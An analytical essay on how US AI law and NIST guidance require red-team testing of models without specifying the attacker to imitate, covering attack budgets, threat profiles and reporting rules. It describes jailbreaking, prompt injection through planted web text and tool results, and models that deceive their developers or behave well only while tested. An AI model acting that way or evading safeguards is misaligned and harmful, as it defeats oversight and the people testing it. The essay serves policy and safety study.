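# Red-Teaming Duties Without a Defined Attacker in United States AI Law

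## What does it mean to define the attacker in a red-team test?

AI red-teaming is structured testing of an AI system for flaws, usually by people who use an attacker's methods. A tester might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or hide an instruction in a web page to see whether an AI agent that reads the page obeys it. The result depends on whom the tester imitates, since a teenager with a free afternoon will not get the same answers from a model as a state laboratory with a year's funding. An adversary specification describes the attacker a test assumes, covering identity, goal, skill, knowledge, access and resources.

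Lawmakers in the United States have relied on red-team testing without specifying the attacker a test should imitate. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of the most capable models to report red-team results to the federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but do not order red-teaming by name. An executive order binds the federal agencies under the president and can bind companies only through powers that a statute already grants. In 2023, that statute was the Defense Production Act, as Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted. A statute binds any person or company the legislature names in it, while an agency rule binds them only within the authority a statute gives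 the agency.

### From war games to AI models

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, organizations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for much the same work.

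The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, still includes an adversary in its definition of a red team. Its glossary describes a team authorized to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organization's security. The exercise is meant to improve the organization's defense by showing what a successful attack would do and which protections work in operation. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, in a related definition adapted from a NIST catalogue of security controls, describes a red-team exercise as a simulated attack by an adversary under conditions that reflect the real world. Under either definition, a red team needs an adversary to emulate.

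AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming" more readily than the method. Geiger and Chopra observed that the 2023 order's definition of AI red-teaming did not necessarily require adversarial methods. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call adversary emulation the defining feature of red-teaming and complain that AI teams seldom do it properly. They compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on the older cybersecurity practice. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, when a team and its client normally agree on the scope and the threat to imitate. This comparison covers only what researchers publish, and companies may do better in private. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own operations, describes a standing classification of threat models that guides its testers.

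Some practitioners, including Majumdar and colleagues, object to treating red-teaming as strictly adversarial. They regard it as a broad exercise in critical thinking, open to lawyers and managers as well as hackers. Their objection is sound for many flaws, since a model can harm an honest patient by giving bad medical advice. But the argument is weaker when the feared harm is deliberate, as with a weapon or a cyberattack, because someone has to want the harm and work to cause it. A looser definition also makes it easier to use the word to cover for inadequate testing. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry practice and concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

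### The parts of a specification

Researchers already have most of the vocabulary for defining an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a complete example of how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The attacker in that example is a "novice", one person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, who tries for more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm.

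The attacker's identity and goal come first because they determine what the testers ask the model for. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that a person on that path would plausibly make, and the red team tries to get the model to answer them. The same capability can serve different attackers. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST, gives the example of automated searches for software flaws. Under the guidelines, a developer should profile a criminal organization and a nation state separately because they would use such searches in different ways.

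An attacker may know a great deal about a subject such as microbiology, or be good at jailbreaking, which means phrasing requests to get around a model's restrictions, without having the other skill. Clymer and colleagues assume an attacker who is a novice in the subject, but the developer they describe hires testers for their record at evading safeguards. This errs on the side of caution. A developer that hired only biologists would be testing against a different attacker, one who knows the subject but may not know how to jailbreak a model.

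Knowledge means what the attacker knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, by someone who knows everything including the model's internal design, from black-box attacks, by someone who can send queries and little more, with a range of gray-box cases between. Access is separate from knowledge, though attackers with more of one tend to have more of the other. An attacker with the least access can only use a chat window. One with fine-tuning access can train the model further on examples they choose, which may weaken its refusals. An attacker with the most access has the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft advises developers to consider each level of access and find the lowest one at which the red team succeeds.

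The last element to define is the attack budget, which is the time, money, computing power and number of attempts the attacker may use. Budget and skill are partly interchangeable, since a person who cannot invent a jailbreak may still be able to buy one. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price is one a novice might conceivably pay.

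A definition of the attacker can be short. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on an AI system trained to attack other models, gives one in a few paragraphs. The attacker may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small number of unprivileged files. It may query the target a limited number of times, and it often has access to the probabilities the target assigned to the words in its own output, which is more information than a stranger planting text on a website would usually have. Readers can dispute any of these choices only because the paper states them.

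It is easier to specify an attacker than to assemble a red team that matches it. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to have means at least equal to those of the assumed attacker and to be paid well enough to try hard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in its draft that a company may be unable to reproduce a malicious actor's time, equipment or niche expertise, and that imitating one realistically would sometimes be dangerous or unethical. It proposes making the testers' job easier in other ways, such as giving them extra access to the model or splitting a hard task into pieces. How much help is needed to make up for missing expertise is a matter of judgment.

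Practitioners seem to think red-teaming still lacks good specifications. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for rigorous, "adversary-calibrated" red-teaming second among security projects for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the company could gain from the recommendation.

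### Misuse, theft and a model that evades control

A specification must first identify which of three different adversaries is meant, and lawmakers often don't distinguish between them. Order 14110 defined, partly through examples, a dual-use foundation model, its term for a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The examples included helping non-experts who want weapons, powerful hacking, and evading human control through deception. The adversary in the weapons example is a person using the model as a tool, while in the deception example it is the model itself.

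The ordinary case is misuse, in which a user with legitimate access uses it for a forbidden purpose. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this unauthorized use. The attacker wants to get around restrictions the owner has placed on the model's output, an aim Vassilev and colleagues call "misuse enablement". The test examines safeguards such as refusal training, output filters and account bans.

A thief who copies the weights faces only the model's refusal training. The stolen model runs on the thief's own computers, where the developer has no filter in place and no account to close, and the thief can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The company's security is the barrier to theft, so the appropriate test is a conventional one in which a team tries to break into the network or recruit an insider. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* excludes security against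 model theft from its scope. A developer could therefore follow those principles faithfully and report strong safeguards without telling the public anything about how easily a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

The third adversary, a model that works against its own developer, fits the template poorly. Sinha and colleagues write that the software itself is the adversary in this case, and that the nearest parallel in security practice is the insider threat. Testers cannot choose the model's skill, which tends to grow with each release. Its access consists of the permissions the developer gave it, and its goal may be unknown. A model that recognizes a test may also behave well while the test lasts. This problem affects misuse testing too, so Clymer and colleagues need a separate argument that the model behaves in evaluation as it will in use. Gekker and colleagues therefore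 treat attacks by AI systems on their own hosting infrastructure as a separate project with its own threat models.

### Which kind of test needs an attacker

Much of what developers publish as red-teaming is capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, and score its answers, without anyone having to play an attacker. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes this from red-teaming safeguards, and tells evaluators measuring capability to push performance as high as they can with better prompts, added software or fine-tuning. Safeguards only interfere with that measurement.

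A safeguard test does need a defined attacker, because whether someone can get the dangerous answer despite the defenses depends on who is trying. Clymer and colleagues show how to combine capability and safeguard tests. Capability evaluations on a version of the model that answers everything establish that it could help with the harm. A red team then attacks the protected version, and each member's results form a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent. Experts separately estimate how long attackers of the assumed type would keep trying. The safeguards are good enough if the effort required exceeds what those attackers would be willing to spend by enough to bring the remaining risk below a set threshold. Both the effort required and the willingness to spend it depend on the type of attacker, so the developer would have to redo the calculation for a different one.

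Capability evaluation also depends on the attacker to some extent. If a threat actor could put more effort into drawing out the model's abilities than the evaluators did, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to account for that gap when they interpret the scores. An evaluator can therefore run a capability test without defining an attacker, but must define one to explain what the score means for public safety.

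### Ten attempts or a thousand

The budget is the easiest part of the specification for developers to leave out, but an attacker's chance of success depends on it. As an illustration, suppose each attempt to extract a forbidden answer has a 0.2% chance of success, independent of the other attempts. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.002)^N, which is about 2% for 10 attempts and about 86.5% for 1,000.

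A tester in the attacker's place who stops after 10 attempts will see no failure about 98 times in 100 and will honestly report that the model passed. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, the tester would need roughly 1,500 attempts. A model that "passed red-teaming", with no attempt budget stated, may therefore still fail against most people who spend an afternoon attacking it with a script. Research on adversarial attacks has a history of the same error. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly published defenses tested against weak attackers, only for stronger ones to break them.

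In real attempts, the odds of success differ from one harmful request to the next, and Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from this fact in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The table compares the simple case with an equally artificial one that has the same average success rate, in which attempts succeed 2% of the time for one request in ten and never for the other nine.

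| Attempts per request | Success if every request has odds of 0.2% | Success if one request in ten has odds of 2% and the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 10.0% |

A test of 10 attempts can hardly distinguish these two models, though one is far more dangerous in the hands of a persistent attacker. Feng and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to describe how the chance of success varies across requests. They derive that, for large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests are nearly unbreakable. At α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken. From 100 attempts per request, they could predict the success rate at 1,000 with an average error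 of under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a naive method. A tester who can make only a limited number of attempts can therefore estimate what an attacker who makes many more would achieve, provided the attack method and the kind of request stay the same.

Attempts can also fail to be independent in other ways. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the developer closes after the fifth suspicious prompt may never send a sixth. Clymer and colleagues account for bans by including the time it takes to get a new account in the attacker's effort. They also use "attempt" to mean a whole campaign of more than two weeks, while Feng and colleagues use it to mean a single try at one request. Ten attempts therefore take at least twenty weeks under Clymer and colleagues' definition, but only a few minutes of typing under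 Feng and colleagues'.

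## What did Executive Order 14110 require companies to test and report?

Executive Order 14110, dated October 30, 2023, defined AI red-teaming, directed NIST to write guidelines for it, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require certain companies to report their results. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), briefly mentions who might misuse a model. These mentions appear in provisions with different purposes, and none specifies whom a tester should imitate.

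### The definition in section 3(d)

The definition of red-teaming has two sentences, and only the first uses "means", the word drafters usually use to set a term's limits. That sentence covers any "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Section 3(e) defines an AI system as almost any software, hardware or tool that runs at least partly on AI. The order does not define "structured", "flaw" or "vulnerability".

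The rest of the definition describes common practice. Testing happens "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The word "often" means that a test on a live product would also count, as would one that outsiders ran without the developer's help. According to the second sentence, red-teaming is "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods", so both the team and the methods are optional. If an employee asks a chatbot a fixed list of medical questions and scores the answers, the exercise meets the definition because it is a structured effort to find flaws, even though nobody has played an attacker.

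The second sentence of the definition ends with examples of what testers look for, in an open list introduced by "such as": harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviors, limitations, and risks from misuse. A discriminatory output can hurt a job applicant who has never used the system, and a limitation such as weak arithmetic can exist without an attacker. Misuse implies a person with a forbidden purpose, but the definition doesn't specify who that person is, what they know or how long they will keep trying.

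The definition is likely broad in part because it had to serve the whole order, which mentions red-teaming eight times by Feffer and Sinha's count. Section 10.1, for example, called for recommendations to federal agencies on testing the generative AI they use, including by red-teaming. An agency that buys a chatbot to deal with the public has good reason to test it for discrimination. The reporting duty in section 4.2 used the same term, even though that duty rested on national defense.

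### Who had to report, and on what authority

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the reporting duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over the supply of materials and services for national defense. The order cites the act as a whole, but the law firm Covington thought the most relevant provision was 50 U.S.C. § 4555, which lets the president obtain information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense.

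The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so it could begin before a model existed. Section 3(k) defined such a model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be used in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that it would. The definition expressly included models that reached users with safeguards in place.

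The Secretary was to set more exact technical conditions. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, including those with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days and 10^23 in under 17 minutes, though real training runs are slower.

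Section 4.2(b) applied the interim duty to "any model" above the computing thresholds, which suggests that computing power alone was enough. Covington read the thresholds as an additional condition, so a model also had to meet the section 3(k) definition. That reading works for large chatbots but makes little sense for biological models. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences hardly uses "broad data" or applies "across a wide range of contexts", so the lower threshold for such models would have covered almost none of them.

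### Results "based on guidance developed by NIST"

A covered company had to report its training activities and how it protected them, who held the model weights and how it secured them, and red-team results. The results clause, section 4.2(a)(i)(C), covered a model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST", along with any measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to produce that guidance. The guidance was meant "to enable developers of AI" to conduct red-teaming tests and excluded AI used as part of a national security system.

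The order thus left the choice of attacker to NIST. The agency could have described one or more attackers, and companies would then have reported how their models performed against them. It could also have left the choice to developers, since the order called only for "appropriate" guidelines, procedures and processes. The later federal guidance shows how NIST used this freedom.

The results clause also blurred the difference between testing safeguards and measuring capability. It referred to mitigations that "improve performance on these red-team tests", and a model can improve in that sense only by resisting the testers. But some of the subjects companies had to report on in the meantime were capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, where a high score means the model is more dangerous. A company could plausibly have submitted either kind of result under the same heading.

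The definition and the reporting clause also differ on what to test, since the definition concerns flaws in an AI system and the reporting clause concerns a model's performance. Feffer and Sinha found that many commenters to NIST, including OpenAI and Mozilla, wanted the agency to treat systems and models separately. A system includes the user interface, the data infrastructure and other components around the model, and an attacker can target any of them. OpenAI told NIST that it would red-team ChatGPT again after changing the product's interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

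### The interim list and its hints of an attacker

The reporting duty was due to start about six months before the guidance was due. To cover the gap, the order listed four subjects on which companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had already done. Only the biological item identifies an actor. It concerns "lowering the barrier to entry" for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The table shows the four subjects alongside the order's other hints about who might attack or misuse a model.

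| Provision | Subject | Words describing an actor | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(k)(i), which models count | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "non-experts" | Money, time, number of people, skill at jailbreaking |
| 3(k)(ii), which models count | Powerful cyberattacks | None | Everything about the attacker |
| 3(k)(iii), which models count | Evasion of human control through deception | None; the model itself, by implication | The model's goal and permissions |
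| 4.2(a)(i)(A), security of training | Integrity of the training process | "sophisticated threats" | Identity, goal, access, budget |
| 4.2(a)(i)(C), interim list | Biological weapons | "non-state actors" | Skill, money, time, access to the model |
| 4.2(a)(i)(C), interim list | Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits | None | Everything about the attacker |
| 4.2(a)(i)(C), interim list | Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | None | Whether a person or the model is acting |
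| 4.2(a)(i)(C), interim list | Self-replication or propagation | None; the model itself, by implication | The model's goal and permissions |

"Non-experts" and "non-state actors" call for different tests. A terrorist group that employs trained microbiologists, for example, is an expert non-state actor. A tester imitating that group would look for help with advanced problems, while one imitating a non-expert would look for basic instruction and troubleshooting. The order uses "non-experts" only to help define which models count as dual-use, so a developer whose model qualifies because it helps beginners could still test it against some other attacker.

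The order's phrase "sophisticated threats" comes closest to the language of conventional security, but it refers to threats to the training process. The company had to describe its physical and digital defenses against such threats, and the clause did not require a red team to test those defenses. The neighboring clause on protecting model weights mentions no attacker, although an attacker's skill and resources matter most in theft.

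The interim list also omitted dangers that the order named elsewhere. It included biological weapons but not the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons or the deception covered by section 3(k). For example, it did not mention results from testing whether a model would help make a nerve agent. It also left out discriminatory output, one of the first examples in section 3(d).

The order's drafters were willing to be specific about whom they feared. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) deal with "foreign malicious cyber actors" who might rent American cloud computing to train models. The rules these sections called for would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to record a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. However, these provisions were about identifying real customers, which is a different task from inventing a plausible attacker for a test.

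### Did companies have to run any tests?

Several commentators read Executive Order 14110 as requiring companies to test their models as well as report results. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, wrote in *Emerging trends in regulating generative AI* that developers of dual-use foundation models had to red-team their systems under the forthcoming standards and submit the results. Covington wrote that the order "requires red-teaming", and the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, said section 4.2 imposed both testing and reporting requirements. The White House instead wrote that developers "must share the results of all red-team safety tests", as quoted in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

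During the interim period, companies had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four subjects. This did not require them to conduct tests, so a company that had done none had no results to report. The White House's "all" was also too broad, because the requirement did not cover tests on other subjects.

It is less clear whether companies had to test their models after NIST issued its guidance. The main clause refers to the results of "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance", which seems to imply that every finished model would have test results. The order's stated aim was to "ensure and verify" the availability of safe and reliable AI, and letting companies avoid reporting by not testing would frustrate that aim. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted to require tests could have used this wording to argue for them.

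The better reading is that the order required companies to disclose any red-teaming they did, but left them to decide whether to do it. Section 4.2(a)(i) required companies to provide "information, reports, or records", and section 4.1(a)(ii) referred to enabling developers to test. The order relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which contains the power to gather information. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, contrasted this with Title I, which contains the act's main power to compel. A power to collect records from industry is a weak legal basis for ordering a company to run a new experiment.

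The reporting clause did not make release depend on a good test result. Section 4.2(a)(i) required companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis", but it set no deadline tied to release and did not require them to wait for approval. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023), by contrast, described companies submitting results for government review before releasing a new model.

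This arrangement gave companies a reason to test less. A developer that ran a single easy test could truthfully report a pass and avoid having to disclose the many failures that harder tests would have found. Companies did not have to state what attacker they had assumed or how many attempts their testers had made, so an official comparing this report with a more thorough developer's might have concluded that the careless developer had the safer model. Large developers had other reasons to test, including their reputations and their own published policies, and the order added little to these.

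### Criticism of the definition, and the case for breadth

Security specialists objected early to the order's use of "red-teaming", a term from their field. Geiger and Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the order's definition was "clearly not limited to security". They thought it arguably covered penetration testing, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and automated scanning, each of which has its own method. They worried that officials carrying out the order would treat these as interchangeable.

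NIST invited public comment on its tasks under the order in December 2023 and lists more than 240 responses. One came from the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research and whose members included Geiger. Mitchell (2024), in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*, reported that the council emphasized the distinction between security and non-security testing. The council supported both kinds, and in its summary of the filing it called testing a key safeguard against discrimination, bias and inaccuracy as well as poor security. It described testing as only one component of a program that should also include risk assessment and plans for responding to incidents.

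HackerOne (2024), which runs bug bounties and so had a commercial interest in the outcome, complained that the order and NIST's notice used "AI red teaming" as a generic term for several techniques. It asked for a guide setting out the purpose, method and measures of success for each. Google, in comments that Feffer and Sinha analyzed, called the term a confusing "catch-all". Feffer and Sinha found the order's definition "strikingly vague" and noted that it did not specify who should take part or what resources they should have.

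The definition in section 3(d) could cover widely different exercises in their survey. In some, crowdworkers or conference visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. In others, developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. The assumed attacker also varied across the research papers in the survey. In some, it was a person who could only send prompts. In others, it was someone who could tamper with the training data or had the computing power to search for effective attacks automatically. Feffer and Sinha suggested that future guidelines might have researchers state and defend such assumptions.

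There is still a good case for a broad definition, since many harms from AI involve no attacker. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET 2024) recommended that NIST's guidelines cover both safety and security, with different participants for different risks. It suggested testing for weapons risks with subject-matter experts, who can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous only in expert hands, and testing for discriminatory output with members of the communities it might harm. Geiger and Chopra also welcomed the order's recognition of such testing. Despite their criticism, Feffer and Sinha found that in every case they studied, red-teaming had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

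A broad definition can also cover threats that security practice was not designed for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told NIST that it understood red-teaming as an active search for specific capabilities. This definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it suits a test of whether a model will deceive its own developer. But Apollo also warned that evaluators risk measuring the wrong thing without a clear threat model, meaning an account of how a behavior could lead to harm.

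The dispute over the definition's breadth is therefore partly separate from the order's failure to define an attacker. A definition limited to security would have required testers to imitate an adversary, as NIST's cybersecurity definition does, but a company could still have chosen a weak one. The order could also have kept its wide range of harms and required testing against a stated attacker wherever the harm was deliberate.

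Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) proposed something close to this in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, written for the nonprofit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They divided red-teaming into stress tests by company staff, stress tests by outside experts, large public contests, and "adversary simulation", in which skilled people pursue a malicious goal over a long period. They wanted NIST to reserve the simulations for severe misuse and to base them on detailed threat models of well-resourced, persistent attackers.

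Ee and colleagues cited a study by RAND, the policy research organization, in which each of 14 three-person teams of researchers planned a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet, to show what attackers could manage without the model. Eight experts in security and biology judged the plans. Ee and colleagues doubted that such exercises would be worth the cost for smaller or unintentional harms. They also advised NIST against prescribing exact methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, because rigid methods soon become obsolete.

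The order's wording has remained in use since its revocation in 2025. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes section 3(d) in full. Later that year, Majumdar and colleagues gave a working definition of red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, "typically conducted in controlled environments with developer collaboration". Their definition closely follows the first sentence of section 3(d) but omits the adversarial methods.

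## Did federal guidance ever supply the attacker, and what remains after the 2025 revocation?

Executive Order 14110 left the choice of attacker to NIST, and NIST passed most of that choice on to developers. Its most detailed guidance briefly describes several kinds of attacker as examples but does not specify their money, time or number of attempts. NIST does not appear to have finished that guidance, and a proposed rule on reporting test results never took effect. As of December 2026, federal testing of advanced models is voluntary.

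### The generative AI profile

NIST released two relevant documents in July 2024, the month its guidance was due. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues) describes the first, AI 600-1, as a companion to the general, voluntary AI risk framework that NIST had issued in January 2023. AI 600-1 covers generative AI in every industry and risks ranging from confidently stated falsehoods to help with weapons, so no single definition of an attacker would have suited it.

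Its discussion of red-teaming sorts exercises by who carries them out: members of the public, specialists, a mix of the two, or people working alongside an AI system. These categories don't identify the attacker the testers are imitating, since a microbiologist can play either an amateur or a trained terrorist.

### Threat profiles in AI 800-1

The second document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), deals only with deliberate misuse, so it comes closer to specifying an attacker. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to keep a list of "threat profiles". Each should specify the worrying capabilities, "a threat actor or actors who might use them to cause harm", and the malicious task, but the main text names no actor for the developer to start from.

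Much of the draft depends on that list. The developer estimates how often the listed actors would try to misuse the model, sets a threshold of unacceptable risk for each profile, and judges how likely each actor is to steal the model. When the developer red-teams its safeguards, it compares the team's expertise, resources and time with those of "a relevant threat actor". A developer that left foreign laboratories off its list could follow all of this advice without discovering that its red team was too weak to simulate an attack by one.

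The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept this structure in its second draft, from January 2025. Developers should identify "the threat actor or actors that may misuse the model" before training begins, drawing on real data, case studies or expert opinion. They should also explain how they chose their profiles and why they think the list is complete.

The institute softened some of its red-teaming advice between the first and second drafts. In the first, it told developers to verify that an adequately resourced red team had failed before concluding that an attacker would probably fail. In the second, it asks them to evaluate whether such a team can succeed, which puts less of the burden of proof on the developer. It had also told developers to rely on outside experts with meaningful independence, but now lists independence as one of several factors in choosing a team. The institute dropped its advice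 to state how long the results should hold, and it replaced the risk threshold for each profile with advice to match safeguards to expected capabilities.

The second draft gives more precise advice on record-keeping. It calls for a description of each exercise's goal and of the team's composition, expertise, resources, level of access and available time. An outsider could use such a record to work out much about the attacker the test simulated, regardless of which attacker the developer had in mind. The list omits the number of attempts, which can decide whether a model passes.

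### The attackers in the appendices

The institute also added appendices on particular dangers. The one on chemical and biological weapons distinguishes states, which often have several expert scientists and specialized facilities, from non-state actors. It then gives three "illustrative" profiles of non-state actors:

- an organized violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to suitable facilities;
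- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant branch of biology;
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

Developers can rate each potential attacker on scientific skill, available time, ability to get materials, and ability to use a model, including getting around its safeguards and stealing its weights.

A federal agency had therefore named attackers, but only as profiles that "could be considered", and it gave no figures. Clymer and colleagues described their novice's budget in dollars and weeks. The phrase "limited expertise and resources" would fit both that novice and someone with $500 and a single weekend.

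The choice among the three profiles would matter a good deal. The institute noted that a model adds less risk when an actor is already likely to succeed, such as a professional laboratory synthesizing a known pathogen. The appendix also describes uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Developers choose the attacker in these studies when they recruit participants, since undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers represent different kinds of attackers.

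The appendix on hacking has no comparable list of ready-made profiles. The institute observed that developers often cannot predict what each attacker would do, and suggested that they group attackers who behave alike. Defenders usually separate hackers tied to a nation state from criminals seeking money. They may then divide these groups by skill, such as whether they exploit unknown flaws or use off-the-shelf tools, or by purpose, such as espionage or sabotage. The institute also mentioned brokers who sell access, politically motivated hacktivists and individuals who simply want to do harm.

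The institute gave a worked example of how a model might increase the damage. Suppose a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's working time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the model increases the harm from that kind of attack by a quarter. The institute warned that real effects are unlikely to be this simple, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or because quicker attacks may attract new attackers. Even in the simple version, the amount of added harm depends on whose attacks the developer counts, since losses to ransomware and losses to hacktivists differ greatly in size.

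The hacking appendix also addresses the attack budget more clearly than the rest of the draft. An attacker debugging an exploit on a private copy of the target can let the model try many times, while one attacking a closely monitored remote system may need it to work on the first try. A model that succeeds once in 50 tries would be useful to the first attacker but nearly useless to the second. The institute advised developers to consider which situation applies, but it left the number of tries to them.

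The table sets the second draft against the usual parts of an adversary specification.

| Part | What the second draft offers | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Three non-state profiles for chemical and biological weapons; broad groups for hacking | Which to use, and whether to use any |
| Goal | Example scenarios, such as releasing a transmissible agent or disrupting infrastructure | The task the red team receives |
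| Skill | Rough levels, from limited expertise to a doctorate | Skill at jailbreaking |
| Knowledge | At least as much information as an attacker would have | How much that is |
| Access | Every level an attacker might have, from an interface for queries to the weights | Which level should decide a release |
| Attack budget | Time and resources compared with a relevant attacker's | Every figure for money, hours and attempts |

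Even a developer that filled in the right-hand column might not publish it. The institute suggested that companies could share broad categories of threat actor with the public but should think carefully before releasing detailed profiles. This caution is reasonable, since a full account of how an attacker might get a weapon could help someone get one. But the public may then learn only that a company considered "non-state actors", and not whether it meant a disciplined group or a lone amateur.

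### Was AI 800-1 ever finished?

The institute released the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order. NIST (2025) invited comments until March 15, and the notice still included that invitation after a February 4 update. The revocation did not automatically withdraw the draft, because the institute had also based it on the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 presidential memorandum.

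No final version of AI 800-1 seems to have followed. In a March 2026 update to the company blog post *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) described the guide as an active project as of August 2025, but this is weak evidence that anyone was still working on the text. A final version would have been voluntary anyway, and the institute allowed for other practices that might meet the same objectives. The guide's three biological profiles could have shaped compulsory reports only if another rule had relied on them.

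### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to turn the order's reporting duty into a regular procedure. The duty would have applied to any American citizen, permanent resident or organization, and to anyone located in the United States, who trained a model or acquired a computing cluster above the order's thresholds, or planned to within six months (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

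The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It expected new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

A company would have notified the bureau by email each quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days, with seven more days for any follow-up. A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters. Because the schedule was not tied to model releases, officials might have received a test result after the public already had the model.

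The bureau copied the order's loose definition of red-teaming and asked for a model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing", but omitted the order's next words, "based on guidance developed by NIST". Those words were the only link between a company's report and any attacker NIST might have described. Without them, a company could have reported tests against any attacker it chose, even if NIST had finished AI 800-1 with exact profiles.

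The bureau could have closed the gap by asking every company what attacker its testers imitated and how many attempts they made. The proposal required the bureau's questions to cover four topics, including red-team results, but did not limit them to those topics. It is unknown whether the bureau intended to ask about the attacker or the number of attempts.

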